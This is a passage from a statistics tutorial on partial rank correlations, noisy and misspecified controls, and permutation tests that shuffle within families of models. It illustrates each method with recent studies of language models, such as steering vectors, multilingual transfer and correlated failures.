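| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1.2 | −1.3 | 1.56 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.36 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.36 |

The products sum to 2.4, and the squared residuals sum to 3.6 for X and 5.1 for Y, so the correlation between the residuals is 2.4/√(3.6 × 5.1) = 0.56. The formula gives the same number: (0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7)/√(0.36 × 0.51) = 0.56.

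The partial rank correlation formula always gives the same result as correlating the residuals from linear regressions of the ranks of X and Y on the ranks of Z. If the ranks are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the residuals are x − ρXZ·z and y − ρYZ·z. The average of their product is ρXY − ρXZρYZ, which is the numerator of the formula. Their variances are 1 − ρXZ² and 1 − ρYZ², and the square root of the product of these variances is the denominator.

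Regression is more convenient when there are several controls, because their ranks can all go into the same regression. It also works for controls that are categories. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They asked whether steering works better on datasets where the activations for desired and undesired answers are well separated. To control for the dataset, they gave each dataset an indicator variable, equal to 1 for observations from that dataset and 0 otherwise.

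### The test and the interval

The test converts the partial correlation r into a t statistic:

t = r × √((n − 2 − k)/(1 − r²)),

where k is the number of controls. With r = 0.361, 20 models and one control, t = 0.361 × √(17/0.870) = 1.60. On 17 degrees of freedom, that gives the two-sided p-value of 0.13 and the one-sided p-value of 0.065. The confidence interval of −0.11 to 0.70 uses Fisher's z with a standard error of 1/√(n − k − 3) = 0.25.

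Both calculations come from the theory of ordinary partial correlations, which assumes normally distributed variables with linear relationships (Simfit documentation, *partial correlation*). Ranks are evenly spaced, not normally distributed, so the results for them are approximate. A common correction for Spearman's ρ increases the variance of z by 6%, which would widen the interval in the example only slightly, to between −0.13 and 0.71.

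Each further control raises the correlation needed for significance. In a two-sided test at the 5% level with twenty models, the threshold rises from about 0.46 with one control to about 0.51 with five. Each control raises it much more when there are fewer units. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) studies debate within panels of copies of one model. Its analysis averages the models within each of seven families and controls for the accuracy of the panels' initial majority, which gives a partial rank correlation of 0.77. With seven units and one control, the standard error is 1/√3 = 0.58, and the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.97. The paper sensibly treats this result as a sensitivity check, not as a confirmatory test.

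### Rank first, then regress

The order of the steps matters. If an analyst regresses the raw values of Y on size and then ranks the residuals, the ranking can bring the confound back.

This happens easily with rare behaviours, where many models score zero. Suppose that only one of five models ever shows the behaviour, and that it is the second largest. Y then has a correlation of 0.35 with size. (Here the raw values and the ranks give the same figure.) A regression on the raw values predicts one more percentage point of Y for each step up in size:

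| Rank of size | Y | Y predicted from size | Residual | Rank of residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0% | 1% | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0% | 2% | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 10% | 3% | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 0% | 4% | −4 | 1 |

As expected, the residuals have a linear correlation of exactly zero with size. But the four models with identical scores now have different residuals, only because their sizes differ. The largest model with a score of zero falls furthest below its prediction. Ranking then gives these small differences as much weight as the large gap between the one model that shows the behaviour and the rest. The ranked residuals correlate with size at −0.40, so the analyst has replaced a positive association with a slightly stronger negative one.

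Pain, Dudbridge and Ronald (2018), in *Are your covariates under control?*, found the same problem in genetics, where researchers often adjusted a trait for age or sex and then used ranks to make the residuals normally distributed. In simulations with 10,000 observations per variable, this reintroduced a correlation with the control, in the opposite direction to the original. The effect grew with the skew of the trait and the number of ties. Transforming the trait first and regressing afterwards left no linear correlation with the control. The transformation typically weakened the trait's original correlation with the control by only about 5%.

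To compute a partial rank correlation, the analyst should rank X, Y and the controls, regress the ranks of X and Y on those of the controls, and then compute an ordinary Pearson correlation between the residuals. MRC CBU's statistical software help page, *How do I produce nonparametric Spearman partial correlations using SPSS?*, defines the coefficient this way. Running a Spearman correlation on the residuals would rank them again. Papers should state the order, because "we computed the Spearman correlation of the residuals" could mean either procedure. Bhattarai and Alhanai's main text is ambiguous, but they explain in the appendix that they ranked before the regression.

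### What the coefficient estimates

Even when the analyst performs the steps in the right order, the meaning of a partial rank correlation isn't obvious. Qi Liu, Chun Li, Valentine Wanga and Bryan Shepherd (2018), in *Covariate-Adjusted Spearman's Rank Correlation with Probability-Scale Residuals*, object that the traditional coefficient is ad hoc and doesn't correspond to any sensible quantity in the population. The ordinary Spearman correlation does, because it can be written in terms of the probability that randomly drawn units are in the same order on X as on Y. The traditional partial coefficient is calculated by applying a formula designed for straight-line relationships to ranks. The ranks of X need not rise in a straight line with the ranks of size, and a residual such as "1.2 ranks below the line" has no clear meaning outside the sample.

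Their alternative replaces these leftovers with probability-scale residuals. The analyst estimates how X is distributed among models of each size. A model's residual is the probability that another model of its size would have a lower X, minus the probability that it would have a higher one. A model whose X exceeds that of 80% of models its size gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a model in the middle gets 0. The adjusted correlation is the Pearson correlation between the residuals for X and those for Y. If X and Y are unrelated among models of the same size, the population value of this correlation is exactly zero, however X and Y each vary with size.

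Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 200 observations and found it robust and efficient. With twenty models, it is hard to estimate how X is distributed at each size, because almost no two models are the same size. The estimate requires assuming a regression model, although Liu and colleagues recommend a flexible kind that uses only the order of the values.

The two coefficients are very close if the variables are normally distributed, or become so after a transformation that keeps their order. With unlimited data and the pairwise correlations in the example, the traditional coefficient would be 0.361 and the one based on probability-scale residuals 0.354. This difference is tiny compared with an interval from −0.11 to 0.70. The objection is right in principle, but with twenty models it's a poor reason to distrust a result unless the relationship with size is far from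 a straight line in ranks.

The traditional coefficient also need not approach zero when the control explains the whole association, however large the sample. Korn (1984) showed this in *The Ranges of Limiting Values of Some Partial Correlations under Conditional Independence* for Pearson's and Spearman's partial correlations and for Kendall's partial τ. Kendall's version uses the same formula with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on the share of pairs of units that are in the same order on both variables.

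The size of the error depends on the coefficient. Suppose that normally distributed X and Y are connected only through size, and that their correlations with size are as in the example. With unlimited data, the partial Spearman correlation would settle at about 0.01 and Kendall's partial τ at about 0.07. If the Pearson correlations with size were both 0.9, the figures would be about 0.01 and 0.19. The formula subtracts the product of the two correlations with size, which is the right amount for normal variables if those are Pearson correlations. For such variables, Spearman's ρ is close to Pearson's correlation, but Kendall's τ is much lower. A Pearson correlation of 0.52 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.50 and a τ of only 0.35, so the product of two τ values is too small and part of the confound remains. According to MRC CBU's help page, the sampling distribution of partial τ is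 also unknown, so standard p-values aren't available for it. Researchers therefore have good reasons to prefer Spearman's version when adjusting for a confound.

### Confounds with curved effects

Because ranks depend only on order, ranking deals with curves that keep rising or keep falling. It doesn't help when the effect changes direction.

Justus and Vieira (2026), in *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas*, give an extreme example of a confound that partial correlation fails to remove. Let Z have a standard normal distribution, and let X and Y each equal Z² plus independent noise. X and Y are then independent given Z. But both tend to be high when Z is either very low or very high, so neither has any linear correlation with Z, and the partial correlation between X and Y equals the unadjusted one. With a noise variance of 0.1, that correlation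 is 2/2.1, or about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the noise shrinks. Using ranks doesn't help, because the rank correlations with Z are also zero and adjusting for Z again changes nothing.

This can happen with language models, because the smallest may be unable to show some behaviour and developers may have trained it out of the largest, leaving it most common among medium-sized models. If the internal signal also peaks there, adjusting for size will barely change the correlation. A quick plot of X and Y against size would reveal the problem. One remedy is to add a second control, the squared distance of each model's size rank from the middle rank. In the example, that would raise the standard error only from 0.25 to 0.26.

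Justus and Vieira recommend converting X and Y to percentiles among units with the same value of the control, then comparing those percentiles. Liu and colleagues' residuals rest on the same idea. This method works whatever the shape of the control's relationships with X and Y, but it still averages over all values of the control. If X and Y had a positive association among large models and an equally strong negative one among small models, the adjusted correlation could be zero, so a value near zero doesn't show that X and Y are unrelated at every size.

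The form of the control can decide whether a study finds anything. Ross Tieman and Evan Markou, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether two models are less likely to make the same mistakes when their writing differs in structure. They measured this difference by how little it helps to compress one model's responses together with the other's. Across the 703 possible pairs of 38 models, they compared it with how often both models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, beyond what chance would produce. (Since each model appears in 37 pairs, they computed intervals by resampling models, not pairs.)

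Capability is an obvious confound here, because weak models make more mistakes to share. The estimate depended heavily on how the analysis controlled for it:

| Form of the capability control | Adjusted correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Straight line in the raw values | −0.026 |
| Quadratic curve in the raw values | −0.110 |
| Ranks | −0.143 |

If the researchers had adjusted for capability with a straight line, they would have found almost no association. The other two controls allow for curvature in different ways and give similar results. This suggests that the straight line fitted badly and left enough of capability's influence in the data to hide the association. Tieman and Markou argue that the observed relationship with capability supports using ranks, but they acknowledge that adjusting on ranks can leave some of a confound behind if it simply adds to the raw values.

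In this study, the poor control concealed an association instead of creating one. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, by contrast, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) found only minor differences between two kinds of adjustment. They fine-tuned language models and tracked their accuracy on several test sets that differed from the training data. They then correlated these accuracies with each other after regressing out accuracy on the ordinary test set, once with straight lines and once with flexible curves. An analyst can't know in advance which of these two cases a new dataset will resemble, so one who sees a correlation survive or disappear after one kind of adjustment should try at least one other.

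### Noisy controls

A control can also fail because it measures the confound badly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. In their simulated data for 120 days, the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33, which is still highly significant (p < 0.001). The ratings have a reliability of 0.40, which means that 40% of their variance reflects temperature and the rest is noise. Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a spurious association 92% of the time.

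The same correction can be worked out for the example. If the measure of size has reliability R, its correlation with X is √R times what a perfect measure would show, and the same goes for Y. The product of the two correlations is then R times what it should be, so the formula subtracts too little. Dividing the product by R, and each squared correlation in the denominator by R, undoes this. (The result is approximate, since it treats ranks like ordinary scores.)

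| Reliability of the control | Corrected adjusted correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | about 0 |

The correlation reaches zero when the control's reliability is 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55. If the control were that noisy, the true confound could account for the whole association between X and Y, and the researchers would still expect an adjusted correlation of 0.36.

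Noise in X weakens X's correlations with Y and with size in the same proportion, so it shrinks the adjusted correlation but can't produce one where there is none. The same is true of noise in Y. Improving the measurement of the control therefore does more to prevent a false association than improving the measurement of X or Y.

Collecting more data makes this problem worse, because a larger sample estimates the wrong quantity more precisely. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often a test at the 5% level finds an association that the confound fully explains. At a reliability of 0.4, this happens 12% of the time with 30 observations and strong confounding, and 76% of the time with 30,000 observations and much weaker confounding.

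In the example, too, if size explained the whole correlation and the control had a reliability of 0.55, a two-sided test would be significant about 33% of the time with twenty models and about 96% with a hundred, instead of 5%. The smaller sample produces fewer false claims of significance only because it rarely detects anything, and its estimate is just as biased.

Measurements of model size can contain error. Developers of open models publish exact parameter counts, but developers of many commercial models don't, so researchers have to estimate them. Some models also use only part of their parameters for each word, so ranking models by total parameters can give a different order from ranking them by active parameters.

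The larger problem is that parameter count is only a rough measure of capability, which is usually what researchers are worried about when they control for size. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tested 17 models on literary and linguistic analysis, Gemma 4 31B scored higher than much larger DeepSeek and Qwen models. If capability is the real confound in the example, a reliability of 0.55 for parameter count is quite plausible, and the adjusted correlation of 0.36 could be entirely spurious.

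Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate measurement error together with the associations, but these usually need far more than twenty units. A small study can still measure the control more reliably by averaging two benchmarks. If the benchmarks are equally good measures of capability and correlate at 0.7 across the models, each has a reliability of about 0.7 and their average has one of about 0.82. Researchers can also report the break-even reliability, here 0.55, and let readers judge whether the control's reliability is higher.

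### When adjustment shrinks the correlation

As a rule of thumb, Paul Bogdan takes a drop of a third or a half in an association after a simple control as a strong sign that the confound may explain all of it, and that a more rigorous control could reduce it to nothing. In the example, the correlation falls from 0.55 to 0.36, a drop of 34%.

The break-even calculation shows why this is sensible. The control already accounts for 0.30 of the 0.55, or 55%, even though the coefficient falls by only 34% because the formula divides what is left by 0.693. If an imperfect control accounts for more than half of an association, a better one could easily account for the rest.

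However, the rule does not cover a control that works properly. A genuine association that is partly confounded also shrinks when the adjustment is perfect, and then shrinks no further. Bhattarai and Alhanai's results include a case like this. In Qwen 3 14B, the rank correlation between a signal-to-noise measure of separation and the success of steering fell from 0.68 to 0.43, a drop of 37%, after they controlled for the dataset. In Llama 3.2 3B, it rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.70.

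Bogdan's warning hardly applies to Qwen, because the control was which dataset each observation came from. Dataset labels have no measurement error, and adjusting for them doesn't assume a curve of any particular shape, so the adjustment removes every difference between the datasets' average ranks. A drop of a third is worrying when the control is a rough proxy for the real confound, as parameter count is for capability.

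### Which variables to control for

Everything so far assumes that the control belongs in the analysis. A confound has to influence X and Y, or share causes with them. If the control is a consequence of X or Y, adjusting for it can introduce bias.

Suppose the internal signal (X) affects the behaviour (Y) only by making the model more likely to agree with users. If X correlates with agreeableness at 0.7, and agreeableness correlates with Y at 0.7, then X correlates with Y at 0.49 and the partial correlation is exactly zero. A researcher who adjusts for agreeableness would conclude that X doesn't matter, even though X causes Y. Confounding by agreeableness would produce the same three correlations, so the researcher has to know from other evidence what affects what.

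Controlling for a shared consequence of X and Y is worse, because it can create an association between unrelated variables. Suppose X and Y are unrelated and both lower a model's score on a safety test, so that each correlates with the score at −0.6. The partial correlation between X and Y is then (0 − 0.36)/0.64, or about −0.56. It is negative because both lower the score, so among models with the same score, those with less X tend to have more Y.

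Y cannot affect parameter count, because developers fix it before they train the model. Y can affect benchmark scores when they are used to measure capability. If Y is the tendency to refuse questions, models that refuse more will also answer fewer benchmark questions correctly. A researcher may then have to choose between a rough measure of capability that Y does not affect and a closer one that Y partly determines. Tieman and Markou faced a version of this problem, because they calculated capability and shared mistakes from the same benchmark answers. They present the capability terms as analytic controls for a pair's performance.

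Their estimate also depended on which controls they included. When they held constant only the gap in accuracy between the two models, the correlation between structural difference and shared mistakes was −0.037. Adding the pair's average accuracy made it −0.148, and adding the difference in meaning between the two models' responses made it −0.216. The correlation between difference in meaning and shared mistakes went from −0.019 to +0.160 when they held structural difference constant. The two measures of difference correlate at 0.79, so only about 37% of the variation in the ranks of one is left after adjusting for the other. They rightly warn that +0.160 describes this remainder, not difference in meaning as people normally understand it.

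Researchers shouldn't decide what to control for by testing whether each candidate is significantly associated with the outcome. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* notes that researchers often say they have controlled for a variable when they haven't. It includes the example of a study that ruled out differences between patients as confounds because most were not significantly associated with the outcome. With twenty models, a correlation of 0.40 between model size and Y would not be significant in a two-sided test. If size also correlated with X at 0.60, it would still contribute 0.24 to the correlation between X and Y.

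Researchers can't control for everything either, because twenty models leave room for only a few controls. A better design can do more than another control. *The LALA Benchmark* includes two versions of Ministral 3 14B: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the version that its developer trained further to follow instructions. Human judges gave them 2.5% and 34.9% on the same 222 questions. Both have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference, and no regression is needed to rule it out. (This comparison also reveals another possible confound for the example, since adjusting for size would do nothing about a mixture of base and instruction-trained models.)

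Bogdan likewise suggests reorganising the experiment to avoid a confound that is hard to control. The researchers in the example could compare models of nearly equal size that differ in X. If they can alter a model's activations, they could also raise or lower X in one model and count how often it shows Y, which would keep its size and training the same.

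## How many independent units there are and how to get a valid p-value

The p-values of 0.13 and 0.065 for the adjusted correlation in the example assume that the twenty models are independent. Roughly, this means that once we know a model's size, we can't predict its X and Y any better by looking at another model's. Real models rarely meet this assumption because developers release them in families that share training data and architecture, so five sizes of one model usually behave more alike than five models from different developers.

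### What happens when related units count as independent

Suppose the twenty models come from four families of five. The damage depends on how much of the variation lies between families. If family accounts for a share s<sub>X</sub> of the variance in X and s<sub>Y</sub> of the variance in Y, then chance correlations vary about as much as they would across

n / (1 + (m − 1) × s<sub>X</sub> × s<sub>Y</sub>)

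independent models, where m is the number of models per family. With both shares at 50%, the twenty models are worth about 10, and with both at 80% they are worth fewer than 6. If X and Y are in fact unrelated, a two-sided 5% test that counts all twenty comes out significant roughly 18% of the time in the first case and more than a third of the time in the second. (If family affects only one of the two variables, the formula gives 20 and the test works normally.)

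If family accounted for half the variance left in X and Y after adjusting for size, the interval for the adjusted correlation of 0.36 would widen from [−0.11, 0.70] to about [−0.40, 0.83].

The problem is worse inside a single response, because its parts resemble each other closely. Paul Bogdan recorded a small model's activations at every token (a word or part of a word) while it answered 50 test questions. A simple classifier could use the activations at one token to identify which of the 50 responses the token came from with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing.

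Bogdan's analysis of 20 model responses faced this problem. For each response, the team had two matrices that measured how its sentences influenced one another in different ways, and wanted to know whether the matrices agreed. Each matrix had between 1,000 and 40,000 elements. Pooling them all would have given more than 100,000 data points and a tiny p-value.

That p-value would mean little. If the matrices correlate positively in 11 responses and negatively in 9, chance could easily have reversed those numbers. But if each response contributes 10,000 elements, the pooled analysis compares 110,000 elements with 90,000, which makes the difference look decisive. Pooling also mixes in differences between responses, since a response with high values in both matrices adds to the correlation even if the matrices don't match element by element.

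The team instead computed one correlation per response and reported the average and the number that were positive, 18 of 20. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, 18 or more of 20 would be positive only 0.02% of the time, whereas 11 or more would be positive 41% of the time. So the evidence is still strong when the responses are the units. This calculation requires the 20 responses to be independent. If several of them answered the same prompt, an analyst should first average the correlations for each prompt.

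Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added steering vectors to four models' activations to make the models more or less willing to take risks. For comparison, they added eight random vectors to each model under four personas, which gave 32 measurements per model. They counted the eight vectors as the independent units, so a steering effect had to be more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random effect to count as significant. Counting all 32 measurements as independent would have lowered that threshold to 2.7.

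Choosing the wrong unit can also make an interval too wide. Some of the outcomes were questionnaire scores, and Kocielnik and colleagues point out that a steering vector could change the total score by the same amount every time while affecting individual questions very differently. Resampling the questions would then give a wide interval even though the effect on the total was consistent, so they resampled the experimental conditions instead.

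### The permutation test

A permutation test compares the observed correlation with those that appear when the data are in random order. For X and Y without a control variable, the steps are:

1. Compute ρ from the real data.
2. Shuffle the Y values among the models and leave the X values in place.
3. Compute ρ again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The number of shuffles is m, often 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles in which ρ is at least as large as the real one. This number is b. (For a two-sided test, count those at least as far from zero.)
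6. The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

With five models, an analyst can check all 120 possible orders, which is how the one-sided p-value of 8/120 for the correlation of 0.8 was calculated. Twenty models have more than 10<sup>18</sup> possible orders, so the analyst has to estimate the p-value from a random sample of them.

The 1 counts the real order, which is also one of the possible orders. Without it, the p-value would be zero whenever no shuffled correlation was as large as the real one, which would mean that chance could never produce the result. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to 1,500 test questions in *UtilityBench*. People and language models judged how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be, and the two rankings correlated at 0.71. This might only have reflected agreement that some kinds of question were riskier than others, so Lei and colleagues sorted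 the questions into 38 groups, by source and by whether they had an answer, and shuffled the language models' scores only within each group. None of 9,999 shuffles reached 0.71, so the p-value was (0 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0001.

A p-value estimated from random shuffles has some random error. Near 0.05, its standard error is about 0.007 with 999 shuffles and 0.002 with 9,999. Shuffling is fast, so there is little reason to use fewer than 9,999.

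A permutation test requires every order to be equally likely if the null hypothesis is true. This requirement fails when model families differ in both X and Y, because orders that keep similar models together are more likely than orders that scatter them. A permutation test that ignores families is therefore no better than the standard formula.

### Shuffling within families

Oskar Holmström, Marcel Bollmann and Marco Kuhlmann compared both kinds of shuffle in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. Multilingual models partly share internal representations across languages, and researchers have proposed various metrics of this sharing. The study tests which of these metrics predicts transfer, meaning how well a model performs a task in other languages after training on it only in English. It covers 21 models with 125 million to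 14 billion parameters: five each from the BLOOM, OPT, XGLM and Qwen3 families, and one SmolLM3. Each model's transfer score is its average over five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification.

The four metrics measure different things:

- ILO measures how often a token's nearest neighbours, judged by their activations, belong to other languages.
- ANC measures how similarly individual neurons respond to a sentence and its translation.
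- λ is the share of tokens whose activations look more typical of another language than of their own.
- CKA measures whether sentences with similar activations in one language also have similar activations in another.

| Metric | Correlation with transfer | Adjusted for size | p, shuffling across all models | p, shuffling within families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
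| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.0001 | 0.40 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

(The paper describes its permutation p-values as one-sided, but those from shuffling across all models match two-sided tests. A correlation of 0.14 across 21 models has a one-sided p-value of about 0.28.)

Adjusting for size changed little, apart from raising the correlation for CKA. Shuffling transfer scores across all models gives ILO and ANC p-values of 0.0001, about the lowest possible with 10,000 shuffles. However, these shuffles can assign an OPT model's transfer score to a Qwen3 model. OPT's training data was mostly English, so OPT models score low on both sharing and transfer, and any metric that separates them from the others will correlate with transfer. Without OPT, the correlation drops from 0.90 to 0.78 for ILO and from 0.84 to 0.64 for ANC.

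Shuffling only within families preserves all the differences between families, so a metric gets a low p-value only if it also puts the models within families in roughly the right order. For ANC, 40% of these shuffles gave an overall correlation at least as high as the observed 0.84. Holmström and colleagues conclude that only ILO passes this test, before any correction for testing four metrics. They also acknowledge that their effective sample size between families is closer to five than to 21.

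I trust the result for ILO more than the conclusion about ANC. Within the BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and XGLM families, ANC correlates with transfer at 0.90, 1.00, 0.70 and −0.70, an average of 0.475. If the order within families were random, this average would have a standard deviation of 0.25, so a one-sided test on it would give a p-value of about 0.03.

The same test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for ILO and about 0.26 for λ. The two tests can disagree because the overall correlation gives more weight to families whose members are far apart in the ranking of all 21 models. Nobody planned the test on the average in advance, so it doesn't establish that ANC works within families. But given its result, the p-value of 0.40 is weak grounds for saying that ANC works only between families.

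The evidence for ILO also has a gap, because the paper checks for the effects of model size and model family separately. Within most of these families, larger models both share more and transfer better, so size alone could produce a low p-value when the shuffling stays within families. The size-adjusted correlation of 0.84 still includes all the differences between families. Ruling out both explanations at once requires a permutation test that can handle a control variable.

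### Shuffling when there is a control

Suppose the researchers in the example shuffle Y among the twenty models and count how often the unadjusted correlation reaches 0.55. Shuffling breaks Y's link with size as well as with X, so the shuffled data show what chance produces when Y is unrelated to either. If size explained the whole association, X and Y would still correlate at about 0.30, and a two-sided test of this kind at the 5% level would be significant about a quarter of the time.

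Using the adjusted correlation as the statistic removes most of this error, but the shuffled data still have no relationship between Y and size. In 1983 the statisticians David Freedman and David Lane proposed a method that preserves this relationship by shuffling residuals:

1. Regress the ranks of Y on the ranks of size, and keep each model's predicted rank and residual.
2. Shuffle the residuals among the models.
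3. Add each model's new residual to its own predicted rank. The result is a new Y that still depends on size but has no other connection with X.
4. Compute the adjusted correlation between X and the new Y, which includes regressing the new Y on size again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and calculate the p-value as before.

One such shuffle of the five models from the earlier calculation looks like this:

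| Model | Predicted rank of Y | Residual | Shuffled residual | New Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.3 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3.0 | −1.0 | −1.3 | 1.7 |
| D | 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| E | 3.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 5.1 |

The adjusted correlation between X and this new Y is 0.05, compared with 0.56 in the real data. Of the 120 possible shuffles, 26 give 0.56 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.22. The t test from the previous section gives the same figure. Shuffling the ranks of Y directly and recomputing the adjusted correlation gives a p-value of 29/120, or 0.24. The difference is small, as it tends to be with ranks, because the error from shuffling Y is largest when the control has extreme values.

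Freedman and Lane's method is approximate because it uses residuals from an estimated line rather than the true one. It is useful for studies of language models mainly because the analyst can easily account for family structure by shuffling the residuals only within families. With ILO as the predictor and size as the control, this would test whether ILO predicts transfer among models of the same family beyond what their sizes predict.

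### Variables that are dependent but uncorrelated

Even with independent units and no confound, the usual test of Spearman's ρ can give an invalid p-value. Suppose that as X rises, Y rises among base models but falls among instruction-trained models. In an even mixture of the two, the true correlation can be zero, but X and Y are not independent, because a model with an extreme X tends to have an extreme Y in either direction. These extreme models strongly influence the sample correlation, so it varies more from sample to sample than it would if X and Y were independent.

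The standard formula and the ordinary permutation test both assume independence when they work out how much ρ varies by chance. Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, simulated data in which the true correlation was zero and counted how often one-sided tests at the 5% level were significant. With 20 units, the false positive rates included these:

| Simulated data | Standard t test | Ordinary permutation test | Yu and Hutson's test |
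| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent normal variables | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Half correlated at 0.3, half at −0.3 | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Half correlated at 0.6, half at −0.6 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 5.3% |
| Half correlated at 0.9, half at −0.9 | 9.3% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Points on a circle | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.7% |

On a circle, a point with an extreme X has a Y near the middle of its range, so the correlation varies less than the usual tests assume, and those tests almost never reject the null hypothesis. Larger samples don't help. With 200 units, the standard test still had a false positive rate of 9.5% for the mixture of 0.9 and −0.9.

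They fix this by dividing ρ by τ, an estimate of how variable ρ is. This step is called studentizing. τ² is the average of (x − x̄)²(y − ȳ)² across the units, divided by the product of the two variances, all computed on ranks. τ is close to 1 when X and Y are independent and higher when extreme values occur together. The analyst computes ρ/τ for the real data, then shuffles Y repeatedly, recomputing both ρ and τ each time, and compares the real ratio with the shuffled ones.

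For the five models with a correlation of 0.8, multiplying each model's two squared deviations gives 16, 0, 0, 4 and 4, which average 4.8. Both variances are 2, so τ² is 4.8/(2 × 2) = 1.2 and ρ/τ is 0.73. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 give a ρ of at least 0.8 and 12 give a ρ/τ at least as high as the observed one, so using the ratio raises the one-sided p-value from 0.067 to 0.10.

Yu and Hutson's studentized test assumes independent units, so it doesn't solve the problem of including several models from the same family. In most studies of twenty models, that is the larger problem, because the usual test is only slightly off unless the dependence between X and Y is strong. The studentized test is most useful when a plot of Y against X looks like a cross, or when the sample mixes two kinds of model that may behave in opposite ways.

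### The lowest possible p-value

A permutation test can't give a p-value below 1 divided by the number of possible arrangements. If researchers average the models in each of four families and correlate the averages, there are 24 arrangements, so even a perfect correlation has a one-sided p-value of 1/24, or 0.042, and a two-sided one of 0.083. With five families, the lowest possible p-values are 0.008 one-sided and 0.017 two-sided.

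Shuffling within families usually leaves far more arrangements. Four families of five models have 120<sup>4</sup>, or about 207 million, while ten families of two have only 1,024. A family with one model, such as SmolLM3 in the study of transfer, adds none.

The limit on the p-value is easy to miss when a test shuffles labels. Kocielnik and colleagues ran such a test on steering vectors, some of which affect what a model reports about its risk-taking and others what it does. They tested whether vectors that affect the same thing point in more similar directions than vectors that affect different things. If such a test had seven vectors, two with one label and five with the other, there would be 21 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value could not be lower than 1/21, or 0.048. With three vectors, one of them labelled differently, it could not be lower than 1/3, however clear the pattern.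 An effect size has no such limit, and Kocielnik and colleagues report in their main text that the effect size for this comparison is at least 1.65 standard deviations in every model.

Sign tests have the same kind of floor. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording a prompt makes language models' answers more varied. They asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a basic prompt and five alternatives, and collected 50 responses for each combination, or 54,000 in all. They compared each alternative with the basic prompt on three measures of diversity at three scales: within each model, between models, and across all responses pooled.

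That makes 108 comparisons for each alternative prompt, but they reuse the same 12 topics, so Schaeffer and colleagues treated the topic as the unit. Their sign test counts the topics on which the alternative prompt gave more varied answers. If the wording made no difference, each topic would have an even chance of favouring the alternative, and all 12 would do so with a probability of 2<sup>−12</sup>, or 0.00024. This is the lowest one-sided p-value possible with 12 topics, and 25 of the 30 tests within models and on pooled responses reached it.

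The smallest p-value the test can give shows that the alternative did better on every topic, but it would be the same whether the gains were tiny or huge, so their size has to be measured separately. With the most effective prompt, for instance, one measure of diversity across the pooled responses rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The same 15 models answered on every topic, so the test is better evidence that the result extends to other topics than that it extends to other models.

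### Data on pairs of models

Some studies measure how similar two models are, so their data naturally have one row per pair of models. Twenty models form 190 pairs, but these pairs are not independent. Each model appears in 19 of them, so one unusual model can affect a tenth of the data. If a test treated the pairs as independent, a correlation of 0.15 would be significant.

The analyst can get a p-value by shuffling the models' names on one of the two measures, so that all of a model's pairs move together. The analyst can get an interval by resampling whole models, as Tieman and Markou did with the 703 pairs in their study of shared mistakes. They drew 38 models with replacement from their 38, formed every pair among the drawn models, left out pairs that matched a model with itself, and recomputed the adjusted correlation. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results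 as the interval.

The adjusted correlation between structural difference and shared mistakes was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval for each benchmark excluded zero on only four. The study's headline interval, from −0.309 to −0.122 around an average of −0.216, uses the ten benchmarks as the units. All ten estimates come from the same 38 models, so that interval mainly reflects how much the average might change with different benchmarks, and much less how it might change with different models.

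Resampling models also gives only a rough interval when there are few of them. A resample of twenty models contains only about thirteen different ones on average. If the original twenty come from a handful of families, the interval will still be too narrow.

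## One-sided or two-sided tests

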